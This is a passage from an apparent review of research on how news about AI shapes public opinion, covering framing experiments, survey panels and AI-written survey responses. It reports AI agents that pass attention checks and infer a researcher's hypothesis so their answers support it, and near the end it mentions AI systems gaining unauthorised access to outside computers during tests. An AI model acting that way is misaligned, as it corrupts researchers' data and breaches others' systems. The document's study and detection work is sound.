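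The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which is just short of significance at the 5% level after adjustment. This may be a chance result, or it may have arisen because people in the second experiment rated only one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. Weighting the two impact estimates equally gives an average of about −0.16. The evidence against displacement is therefore good for capability and likelihood but less settled for impact.

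Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm and more likely to do so, but rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. These ratings don't quite measure concern, since someone may think extinction unlikely and still worry about it more than about biased hiring software. When Quinnipiac asked directly in September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Roser. The similar impact ratings for extinction and bias are also odd. Perhaps a scale that stops at 10 leaves too little room to tell them apart.

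Reading five headlines in one sitting is weak exposure compared with years of coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could give high ratings to both. One concern might displace the other only when people have to choose, for example when dividing a fixed budget between preventing bias and preventing catastrophe. The first two experiments included rankings and a petition, but the published article focuses on the separate ratings.

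The critics' argument also concerns institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A government office with ten staff may have to neglect one risk to work on another even if every voter worries about both. In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

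### A test of which messages people prefer

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reached the seemingly different conclusion that existential risk is an ineffective theme for engaging the public. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, worked with the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State to find messages that would mobilise people to demand AI regulation. The Centre's summary calls this creating "policy demand".

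In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They used *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and the least compelling. A simple score for a message is

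(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the ranking of the 18 messages is probably fairly precise. This method also requires a preference from people who would give every message 6 out of 7 on an ordinary scale.

MaxDiff scores are relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero whether all 18 messages are powerful or none has any effect. A low score therefore doesn't show that a message fails to persuade. The study had no control group and didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but a person's choice of the most compelling message is only a guess about what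 would move her. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, which is a reason to doubt such guesses.

Three messages per theme are also too few to separate the effect of a theme from the effect of its wording. Mental health scored poorly mostly because of one message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme averaged zero. Existential risk came fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the weakest "across all demographics".

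The MaxDiff test is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because headlines about extinction can make people think AI is more dangerous even if the same people find a message about jobs more compelling. An organisation choosing between slogans can use the MaxDiff ranking to decide which to test next. To learn whether a slogan changes support for regulation, it would have to show the slogan to a random half of a sample and ask everyone the same question.

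### The experiments side by side

The table below covers the experiments in which people read news-like texts about AI. It gives one main contrast for each and shows every gap as a positive number. The last column divides the gap by the length of the answer scale because d isn't always available. A dash means there is no comparable figure. Zhang's experiment is missing because the published record describes the data but not the results.

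| Experiment | Sample | Contrast | Outcome | d | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obozintsev | 176 students | Progress or Pandora's box article | Opinions of AI | None detected | — |
| Bingaman and colleagues | 1,936 US adults | Progress or Pandora's box sentence | Support for AI | 0.17 | 5% |
| Mock-article experiment | 3,165 US adults | Favourable or hostile article | Support for developing AI | — | 15% |
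| Kox and Beretta | 139 people | Before or after five incidents | Attitudes and trust | — | — |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people, US and UK | Existential headlines or none | AI can cause existential harm | About 0.2 | 6–7% |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | 1,491 US adults | AI or other science | Trust in the advance described | 0.23–1.22 | — |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 US adults | Favourable or hostile text | AI is good for the environment | About 0.83 | 24% |
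| Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle | 1,151 working-age Germans | Favourable or hostile article | Safety of robots | 0.31 | 6% |
| Silva Luna and colleagues | 862 people in Germany | Benefits or risks stressed | Trust in AI | — | — |
| Hou and colleagues | 815 US adults | Humanlike or mechanical wording | AI's impact on society | Under 0.05 | Under 1% |

The value for Hoes and Gilardi is a rough estimate. It assumes groups of equal size in the third experiment and a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, inferred from the p-value for immediate harm.

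Effects are largest when the question closely matches the text. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the two texts is 0.83 on a question about their subject but only about 0.19 on support for regulation. In the robot experiment, the gap is 0.31 for safety but 0.11 for benefits. A different choice of outcomes would considerably change the ranking of experiments in the table.

The smallest measured effect in the table came from Hou and colleagues' test of humanlike wording, which was also the only comparison in which both texts were supposed to state the same facts.

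The idea that bad news always has more influence than good news has less support. The hostile text had the larger effect in the mock-article experiment, but Brodeur and colleagues' favourable text had more influence on subsidies and household appliances.

The table can't show whether long articles work better than headlines, or whether Americans react more strongly than Germans. Ten experiments that differ in length, subject, year, country and outcome are too few to separate these influences.

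The typical effect of one short reading on general attitudes to AI is probably between 0.1 and 0.4 standard deviations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation with a persuasive chatbot had an effect of similar size, 0.36, on opinions about a universal basic income.

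## Who answers: panels, countries and AI-written responses

Most participants in experiments on AI news belong to an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who volunteered to take surveys, usually for money. They may react to the news differently from the rest of the public, and some now have AI write their answers.

### Panels, quotas and weights

For a *probability sample*, a researcher draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so everyone on it has a known chance of selection. Many of those selected will refuse, but the researcher knows how many. An opt-in panel has no such list, because people join after seeing an advertisement or to earn extra income, and nobody can calculate how likely a given person was to join.

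Panel companies try to compensate with *quotas*. If women make up 51% of adults, the company closes the survey to women once they have filled 51% of the places. Quotas for age, gender and region make the sample resemble the population only in those traits, so the 70-year-olds in an online panel may still be unusually comfortable with computers.

*Weighting* makes a similar correction after the survey. Each person's answers count in proportion to

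weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

so people from under-represented groups count for more.

### When an unrepresentative sample matters

Suppose that 40% of the public but 80% of a panel use AI regularly. A hostile article lowers support for AI by 0.1 points among regular users and by 0.3 points among everyone else. (These figures are invented.) The average effects are then

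- public: 0.4 × (−0.1) + 0.6 × (−0.3) = −0.22
- panel: 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.14

The panel understates the effect by 0.08 points. In general,

error = (users' share of panel − users' share of public) × (effect on users − effect on others)

which here is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The error is zero if the panel has the right share of users, or if the article affects users and non-users equally.

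An experiment can therefore estimate a framing effect accurately even with a sample too unrepresentative for a poll. If regular users rate AI one point higher than other people whatever they read, the panel overstates the public's average rating by 0.4 points. The overstatement is the same in both conditions, so it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one average from the other.

Weighting can repair the error in the example. Each regular user gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and each other person a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, which restores the effect of −0.22. The price is precision, because a few people now have a large influence on the result. With 1,000 respondents, the effective sample size is

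(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500

The correction also requires a reliable figure for AI use in the population, and it works only if non-users in the panel react like non-users outside it.

Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015), in *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments*, tested how much the choice of sample matters. They compared a population-based sample with four kinds of convenience sample, then compared the results of 20 experiments run on both a population-based sample and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many of the effects were similar across samples. By the formula above, this suggests that effects seldom differed much between over-represented and under-represented groups.

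AI may be a less favourable case, because people who earn money at a computer may use AI more than the public does, and experience of AI could change how someone reads news about it. No study seems to have directly compared panel members' everyday AI use with the public's. The nearest evidence is about AI use during surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34% of participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. A researcher could ask about AI use before the vignette, in the same words as a large probability survey, and weight the responses to match that survey's levels of AI use.

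### The same experiment in three countries

Researchers can learn little about Italians from an American panel, even one that perfectly matches the American public. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran one experiment in three countries in October and November 2024. The company Cint recruited 3,979 people in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy, 11,418 in all. The samples matched each country's adults in age, gender and region but leaned slightly young and left-wing.

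Participants read a three-paragraph statement on automation and AI by an invented politician, except for a control group that read nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Because each version contained both a forecast and a promise, either one could have changed readers' answers.

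Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave two arguments for their view, and chose as many of nine policies as they wanted. They could also say they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points (d of about 0.14) and the balanced one by 4.0 points. The optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6 points, but this result is less certain, with p = 0.033 after adjusting for respondents' traits and p = 0.095 in a cruder test without the adjustment. The pessimistic statement also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses in their arguments.

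The effects on specific policies were less intuitive. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution. Perhaps reading anything about the subject made people tick more boxes than the control group did.

About 45% of the control group were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement lowered this share by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic statement had no detectable effect. Battiston and colleagues conclude that "politicizing AI" reduces political mobilisation, but they detected this effect for only two of the three statements. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign, and the researchers could not link the signatures to the statements.

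Some of the effects depended on the reader. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who already expected AI and automation to be bad for jobs. The pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points among people over 65, compared with 0.4 points among people under 35. Differences like these make the composition of a sample matter. A sample of students, for example, would have missed the age gap. With so many subgroups, though, one such gap could be due to chance.

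Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between countries, but their results for each country suggest otherwise. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene.

| Statement | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −5.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| Balanced | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.3 | +2.7 | +10.8 |

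Each figure has a standard error of 2.0 to 2.3 points. The pessimistic statement's effect was 8.1 points larger in Italy than in Germany, and the standard error of that difference is √(2.0² + 2.3²) ≈ 3.0, so p is about 0.008. The table allows nine comparisons between countries, and this one is narrowly non-significant after a Bonferroni correction. But the countries come in the same order for arguments about job losses. The pessimistic statement made these more common by 17.3 points in Italy, 11.5 in the United States and 7.0 in Germany, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between Italy and Germany. A language model sorted the arguments, however, and it may have treated Italian and German answers differently. Overall, the pessimistic statement probably had more influence in Italy.

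The petition results are weaker evidence of a national difference. Willingness to sign fell by 5.1 points in the United States after both the optimistic and the balanced statement, and by 1.4 to 3.0 points in Germany and Italy. The falls are statistically significant only in the United States, but the differences between the countries are not significant.

The pessimistic statement's estimated effect on demand for intervention was 2.7 points in Germany (95% interval −1.8 to 7.2) and a clear 10.8 points in Italy. A researcher who had run the experiment only in Germany might have called the statement ineffective. Most experiments on AI news cover one country, so their readers can't tell whether that country responds more like Germany or Italy.

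Running the experiment in several countries shows whether the effect varies but not why, because participants can't be randomly assigned to a country. Translations, panel quality and current events may all have differed. The American survey, for instance, ended just before a presidential election. All three countries are also wealthy democracies.

### What AI can do in a survey, and how often it does

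Researchers have worried about inattentive respondents for decades, but a newer problem is careful, coherent answers written by a language model. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that take part in a panel with no human involvement.

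Westwood, a political scientist, built an AI agent that answers surveys and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also answered questions about a vignette correctly, so testing whether respondents had read the article would not expose it. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, showed that passing attention checks doesn't take a leading model. They sent three small, freely available models through their own survey 600 times, and the models passed all the embedded attention checks.

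Neither experiment measured how many agents are in real panels. Rothschild and colleagues point out that an agent would need an account with a believable history and would have to evade the checks that companies run across many surveys. They have a conflict of interest, since one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. But the distinction between what agents can do and how often they are used is sound, and three studies have since tried to measure actual use.

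Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of AI help, such as pasted text, in the open-ended answers. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) looks for automated completion among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave five tests for AI to respondents from seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents from each.

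| Study | What it counts | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Open-ended answers written with AI's help | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| *AI Agent Prevalence* | Surveys completed automatically | 11–16% | 1% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing at least one of five tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |

The figures differ partly because the studies count different things. For example, a person who pastes one paragraph from a chatbot but chooses all her own ratings counts in the first row but not the second. Xu and Malkin found no agents.

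Prolific paid for the study in the second row and supplied its detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't check the tool. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripted bots instead of language models.

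Zhang and colleagues made their tests easier to interpret by giving them to 211 people in person, of whom 2.4% failed. If people online fail equally often and the tests catch every agent, the share of agents is

(failure rate − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024)

or about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. These estimates are probably too high, because people online can also fail by pasting text or looking up answers. They would be too low if skilled agents escaped. One agent did escape every time, but its designer knew the tests in advance, and it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

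The differences between platforms are much clearer than the exact rates. The reassuring comparisons of 2015 used Mechanical Turk, which is now the worst source in all three studies and stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Surveys that anyone can enter through a public link are also vulnerable. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that had 32 responses after three weeks and 2,334 a week later, most of them apparently written by AI.

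On most panels, human respondents remain a larger problem than AI agents. In the ten-platform study, differences in human answer quality between panel types mattered several times more than agents or AI help. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes evidence that apparent bots are often people abroad who know little English and want the payment.

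### What automated answers do to a framing effect

Let p be the share of automated responses, τ the effect of the article on people, and α the difference it makes to the automated answers. The experiment then measures

(1 − p) × τ + p × α

Suppose τ is 0.25 and 20% of responses are automated. If the automated answers don't depend on the article, α is zero and the measured effect falls to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, as it would if the same share of readers were inattentive.

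Automated answers can also inflate the effect. A language model can often infer that an article about the dangers of AI should make readers more worried. If it answers accordingly and α is 1.0, the measured effect is 0.20 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.40. Even if the article had no effect on people, the experiment would show an effect of 0.20. Westwood found that his automated respondent could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce answers that supported it. Evidence that people rarely show such demand effects does not rule them out in automated answers.

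If 1% of responses were automated, the measured effect would be between 0.25 and 0.26, even with an α of 1.0. The choice of panel can therefore matter more than any statistical correction.

Automated answers can also distort the spread of opinion. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, note that language models' answers tend to vary less than people's. A smaller standard deviation makes d larger even when the difference in points stays the same.

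People who let AI answer surveys for them may also think well of it, which is a particular problem for surveys about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the researchers' tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people surveyed in person, but removing the suspicious responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22. Random assignment would spread such responses evenly across the versions of an article, so they would distort the overall level of support for AI more than the difference between versions.

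### Countermeasures and what they cost

| Measure | Evidence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people not to use AI | Xu and Malkin found no AI use among 50 people on Prolific who were asked | In an earlier study cited by Rilla and colleagues, up to 24% used it anyway |
| Blocking copy and paste | AI use fell on Mechanical Turk | The quality of answers fell too |
| Recording how people type | In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, this flagged nobody surveyed in person | It needs typed answers and raises privacy concerns |
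| Hidden instructions that software reads | They caught many ordinary agents | Better agents may ignore them, and screen readers may read them to blind people |
| Live interviews by video | Researchers can see who is answering | They take far more staff time and intrude on privacy |

Asking people not to use AI is the simplest measure, but in an experiment on AI news it makes them think about AI before they read the article. Recording how people type is also less useful here than in other research, because most framing experiments ask for ratings rather than written answers. A researcher could add an open-ended question on another subject before the vignette. Excluding people because of what they typed after the vignette would risk post-treatment bias.

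Software that judges whether a text sounds like AI is a poor way to screen out AI-written survey responses. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had language models imitate real respondents to three surveys from before 2020. Existing detectors did little better than chance. A new method that looks for patterns across all of a person's answers did better, but it caught only 27.7% of the AI responses when set to flag 5% of the human ones. At that setting, if 50 of 1,000 respondents were AI, the method would remove about 14 of them along with about 48 real people.

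A better panel may cost less per usable response, even if it charges more for each response. If a response costs $2.00 and 95% are usable, each usable response costs $2.11. If a response costs $1.20 and only 50% are usable, each usable response costs $2.40. These prices are invented, but the ten-platform study reached the same conclusion about panels that recruit their own members directly. Prolific is one of those panels, so its funding of the study is a possible source of bias here too.

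### Simulated respondents for pilots

Researchers also use AI respondents deliberately, by asking a language model to answer as a particular kind of person would, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio. They can test a draft survey on hundreds of these simulated people in an afternoon.

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) checked such simulations against six published *conjoint* studies. In a conjoint study, people choose between options that differ in several randomly varied features, such as two immigrants with different jobs and countries of origin. The researchers gave five models the original participants' traits and the same options to choose between.

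The models reproduced how often people chose options with each feature. They also often got the direction of a feature's effect right, but not its size. The typical error was frequently above 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about as large as a typical effect in such studies. The models did worse on differences between subgroups and never matched individuals' choices well enough to meet the researchers' standard. Results varied between models, often by more than sampling error would explain.

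Even this may overstate the models' performance, since their training data could have included the published results. On the other hand, Hung and colleagues chose affordable models such as GPT-4o, and the best models of late 2026 are much more capable. None of the six studies was about news framing.

*Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly advises that simulated respondents can help find faulty questions in psychological questionnaires early on, but that people have to supply the final measurements. In an experiment on AI news, a simulation could reveal that a question is ambiguous or that the survey software shows the wrong article.

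Researchers should not use simulated responses to set the sample size, because answers that vary too little inflate the standardized effect. Suppose that an article changes opinion by 0.2 points in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1.6 among people and only 0.8 among simulated respondents. The simulated effect is then d = 0.25, for which the earlier sample-size formula gives 251 people per group. The true effect is d = 0.125, which requires about 1,000 per group. An experiment with 251 per group would have only a 29% chance of detecting it.

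## Comparing survey results with real behaviour and real news events

People who read an AI article carefully in a survey may still act differently once the survey is over. To test directly whether a vignette experiment predicts what happens outside it, researchers need people from the population whose behaviour they want to predict, the same information in both settings, and an outcome they can observe without a questionnaire. It is hard to get all three because nobody keeps a record of everything a newspaper reader has read, and most opinions about AI never lead to an action researchers could count.

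A survey can get the level of support wrong but the effect of a text right, so researchers also have to decide which of these should match real behaviour. In an invented example, 60% of people say they would sign a petition after reading about an AI accident and 50% say so after a neutral story, but only 16% and 6% actually sign. The survey overstates willingness by 44 points in both groups, but its estimate of the effect, 10 points, is correct. If 4% and 3% sign instead, the survey gets only the direction of the effect right. This second pattern may be more common for petitions, because few people sign them. Only about 3% signed in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, which leaves little room for an article to lower the real number.

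### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, then accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, recreated these votes in a survey. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens at random from the same municipalities and asked them to accept or reject invented applicants. The descriptions differed in seven traits that closely matched those on the leaflets: sex, age, country of origin, education, language skills, years in Switzerland and degree of integration.

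In the real votes, applicants' origin mattered most. The rejection rate for applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the rejection rate by about 3 points, and sex and age made almost no difference.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five survey formats and later gave one of them to students and staff at a university in Zurich. For each format, they compared 21 estimated effects with the effects in the real votes. A model of the real votes predicts differences between real applicants, and the correlation in the table measures how well the survey reproduced those differences.

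| Format | Average error, points | Largest error, points | Correlation | Accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Two applicants in short texts | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| One applicant in a short text | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Two in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | — |
| The same, students and staff | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | — |

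The best format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The single short text, which looked most like the real leaflet and is also closest to the usual news vignette, showed no statistically detectable effect of origin, even though origin had the largest effect in the real votes. This is the opposite of the error critics usually worry about, which is that surveys exaggerate effects.

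Hainmueller and colleagues think that people paid more attention when they could compare two applicants. Someone who sees one applicant at a time can easily accept all ten without much thought, which contributes nothing to the estimated effect of origin. In the best format, 44% of people rejected at least one applicant, compared with 28% in the single-text format. If that were the only difference between the formats, a 17-point penalty in the best format would shrink to about 11 points in the single-text format (17 × 28/44).

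The rest of the shortfall could be due to chance. The main analysis included only people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. They made up about a third of that age group, or at most about 135 people per format. The general agreement between the survey and the votes is therefore better established than the exact ranking of the formats. Students and staff showed no penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants, and this failure to match the votes is large enough to be a reason for caution about convenience samples.

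Even the best format underestimated how often voters rejected the real applicants, predicting 21% when the actual rate was 37%. Respondents may have wanted to look tolerant to researchers, but that would probably have reduced the penalty for origin as well, and the best format showed no such reduction.

### Two government announcements

The Swiss voters received their information on paper shortly before a decision, but news doesn't reach people so reliably. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared the effect of reading a text in a survey with the effect of real coverage of the same facts. It still measured the outcome with survey questions, so it tests how realistic reading in a survey is, not whether people act on what they read.

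Their first case was a report on the finances of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and Social Security, the public pension system. The trustees of both programmes publish it every spring, so the researchers could prepare. In March 2007 a random group read a short passage saying that Medicare's trust fund would run out in 2018 and Social Security's in 2040. A control group read nothing. On 23 April the trustees published the new report, which triggered the first official funding warning in Medicare's history. Two survey companies then asked the same questions again, one with its original control group and the other with a new sample.

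The second case was a new citizenship test that the US government introduced on 1 October 2008. The survey text looked like a news story, with a headline and a colour photograph of new citizens taking the oath of allegiance.

Barabas and Jerit also analysed the coverage to find which outlets had reported the facts, so that they could compare how answers changed among people whose main news source had reported them and among everyone else. One of the Medicare surveys didn't ask about news sources, so they used a college degree as a stand-in. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

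| Outcome | Survey text | Real coverage, everyone | Real coverage, exposed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows Medicare runs out first (first company) | +15 | −2 | +13 |
| Knows Medicare runs out first (second company) | +22 | +3 | +9 |
| Knows about the new citizenship test | +15 | +1 | +11 |
| Thinks Medicare is in crisis | +11 | 0 | +8 |
| Has no confidence in Medicare's future benefits | +4 | 0 | −6 |
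| Less worried that immigrants take jobs | +6 | 0 | +2 |

None of the changes among people in general is distinguishable from zero. We would expect roughly this result even if the coverage informed those who saw it, because people who missed it dilute the average, as inattentive readers do in a survey. About 30% of the first company's respondents used a source that had reported the dates. If these people became 13 points more likely to know the answer, knowledge in the whole sample would rise by only about 4 points, which is usually too small a change to detect with a control group of 163 people.

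People exposed to the news did learn from it. Each of the three results for knowledge is weak alone, with one-sided p-values between 0.05 and 0.09, but their average is 11 points, with a standard error of about 4.5. The results for beliefs are less clear than the paper's conclusion that real coverage left them unchanged. The average effect is about 1 point, with a 95% interval from roughly −6 to 9, which includes the 7-point average effect of the survey texts. Barabas and Jerit acknowledge that their tests had little power, and estimate a 17% chance that all three would miss belief effects as large as those in the surveys.

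If the difference in beliefs is real, it could have several causes. The Medicare report appeared in 54 newspaper and television stories, nearly all within a week, and competed for attention with events such as the death of Boris Yeltsin. News readers can also choose what to read, skim it and forget it, while survey respondents had the text in front of them only a few questions earlier. In the citizenship case, the oath photograph might have changed beliefs about immigrants more than the facts did, and real stories had other pictures or none.

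Exposure does not explain every gap between survey results and real behaviour. Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo found in Brazil that voters punished a corrupt politician in a survey experiment but did not act when a field experiment gave them the same kind of information about their own mayor. The information did reach these voters, but presumably they already knew other things about their mayor that mattered more to them.

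Plans can also fail for practical reasons. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) notes that intentions predict behaviour less well when people have little control over the action or when taking it is personally risky. Someone may sincerely plan to stop using chatbots after reading an alarming article about AI, then find that her employer requires them.

### What a short text leaves out

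Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, offer a mathematical account of why effects in a survey and outside it can differ even for the same people. They discuss the Brazilian result as an example. In their model, a person judges something by weighing its attributes:

V = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Here u is how good each attribute seems, α is how much it counts, and the weights add up to 1. A survey text mentions only the first k of the m attributes that matter in real life. The model assumes that people then ignore the others but keep the relative importance of those that remain. The weights in the survey must again add up to 1, so each of them grows, and the effect of every attribute grows by the factor

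1 / (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₖ)

Suppose a person's opinion of an AI system in a hospital depends on its error rate (0.2), its effect on waiting times (0.3), its cost (0.1) and her trust in the hospital (0.4). A vignette mentions only errors and waiting times. Their weights add up to 0.5, so both effects are twice as large in the survey as in real life. If the vignette covered everything that matters to her, the effects would be the same size in both. According to Fu and Li, this is a main reason for the close match in Switzerland, where the survey and the leaflets contained nearly the same traits.

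The model doesn't explain why survey formats with the same seven traits performed so differently. It also can't explain why the single short text understated the effect of origin, since leaving traits out can only enlarge effects in this part of the model.

A second part of the model concerns attributes that stand out. When one attribute changes, people may notice it more and give it extra weight, and this can even reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose that a hospital's AI system scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for privacy, that both normally count equally, and that whichever stands out counts double. At first accuracy stands out:

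⅔ × 9 + ⅓ × 4 ≈ 7.3

The hospital then improves privacy from 4 to 5, and the news draws attention to privacy:

⅓ × 9 + ⅔ × 5 ≈ 6.3

The system has improved, but its rating falls by a point. With constant weights, the rating would have risen by half a point. The paper's formal statement makes a reversal sound certain whenever a change alters which attributes stand out most, but a reversal is only a possibility, as the paper's discussion makes clear. An attribute that matters much more than all the others should keep its direction.

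Nobody can observe everything that people consider in real life, so Fu and Li tested the related prediction that effects shrink as a survey mentions more attributes. In 67 earlier experiments on fictional political candidates, the effect of a candidate's gender was smaller when the description was longer. In their own experiment with 1,200 Americans, the gender effect was 0.15 with two attributes, 0.10 with four, 0.03 with six, −0.08 with eight and −0.02 with ten.

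A second experiment with 1,200 people allowed only small differences between the candidates, so that no attribute would stand out. As the model predicts, the effect never changed direction, but it did not shrink steadily. It was 0.45 with two attributes, between 0.10 and 0.15 with four to eight, and 0.27 with ten. Longer descriptions may also weaken effects because people skim them. All of this evidence comes from comparing surveys with other surveys, so it supports the idea that omitted considerations matter but does not show how much any result would shrink in real life.

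The model is a reason to trust the direction of an effect in an AI news experiment more than its size. An article only about job losses makes its readers judge AI by jobs, whereas in everyday life they also think about their own use of chatbots, their politics and other news. Fu and Li recommend first using interviews or a preliminary survey to find out which considerations people really use. They advise against adding every conceivable detail, because an unexpected one can attract more attention than it would in reality.

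### Opinion before and after real AI events

No published study seems to have compared the effect of an AI news vignette with the effect of real coverage of the same event. The closest research follows public opinion while AI is in the news.

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed a Dutch panel several times in 2023 and analysed 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from January to October. A language model classified each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers then linked respondents' reported news use to what those outlets had published. People quickly became aware of ChatGPT, but news exposure did not affect how they thought the chatbot would influence society.

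This resembles the American results, in which people learned facts from the news without clearly changing their beliefs. But the Dutch study included no vignette experiment, so it can't show whether the same people would have reacted to an article shown in a survey. People also remember their news use imperfectly, which tends to hide real effects.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares two representative Swiss surveys, one of 1,514 people before the launch of ChatGPT and one of 1,488 afterwards. In the second survey, people accepted AI less and wanted more human oversight of decisions. News about AI could have made people more cautious, but too much happened between the surveys to attribute the change to a particular event, or even to the news. For example, many respondents had probably tried a chatbot themselves by the second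 survey.

A poll taken only after an event is even weaker evidence about causes. In 2026, after reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during internal tests, the polling company YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible for such incidents. Most respondents (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% chose government and 7% chose the organisation whose computers the AI had entered. On prevention, 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage, 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing, 42% wanted independent audits and 24% favoured self-regulation.

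These figures describe what people think once a pollster has raised the subject, and the differences are large enough to show that Britons prefer outside enforcement to self-regulation. They don't show that the incidents changed anyone's mind, because the poll has no earlier figures for comparison. Support for stricter regulation might have been 61% a month earlier. The published results also don't separate people who had heard the reports from those who learned of such incidents from the question itself. For the second group, the question worked like a vignette that everyone received. YouGov could have estimated the effect of mentioning the incidents by asking a random half of the sample about regulation first, but that wouldn't have measured the effect of the news.

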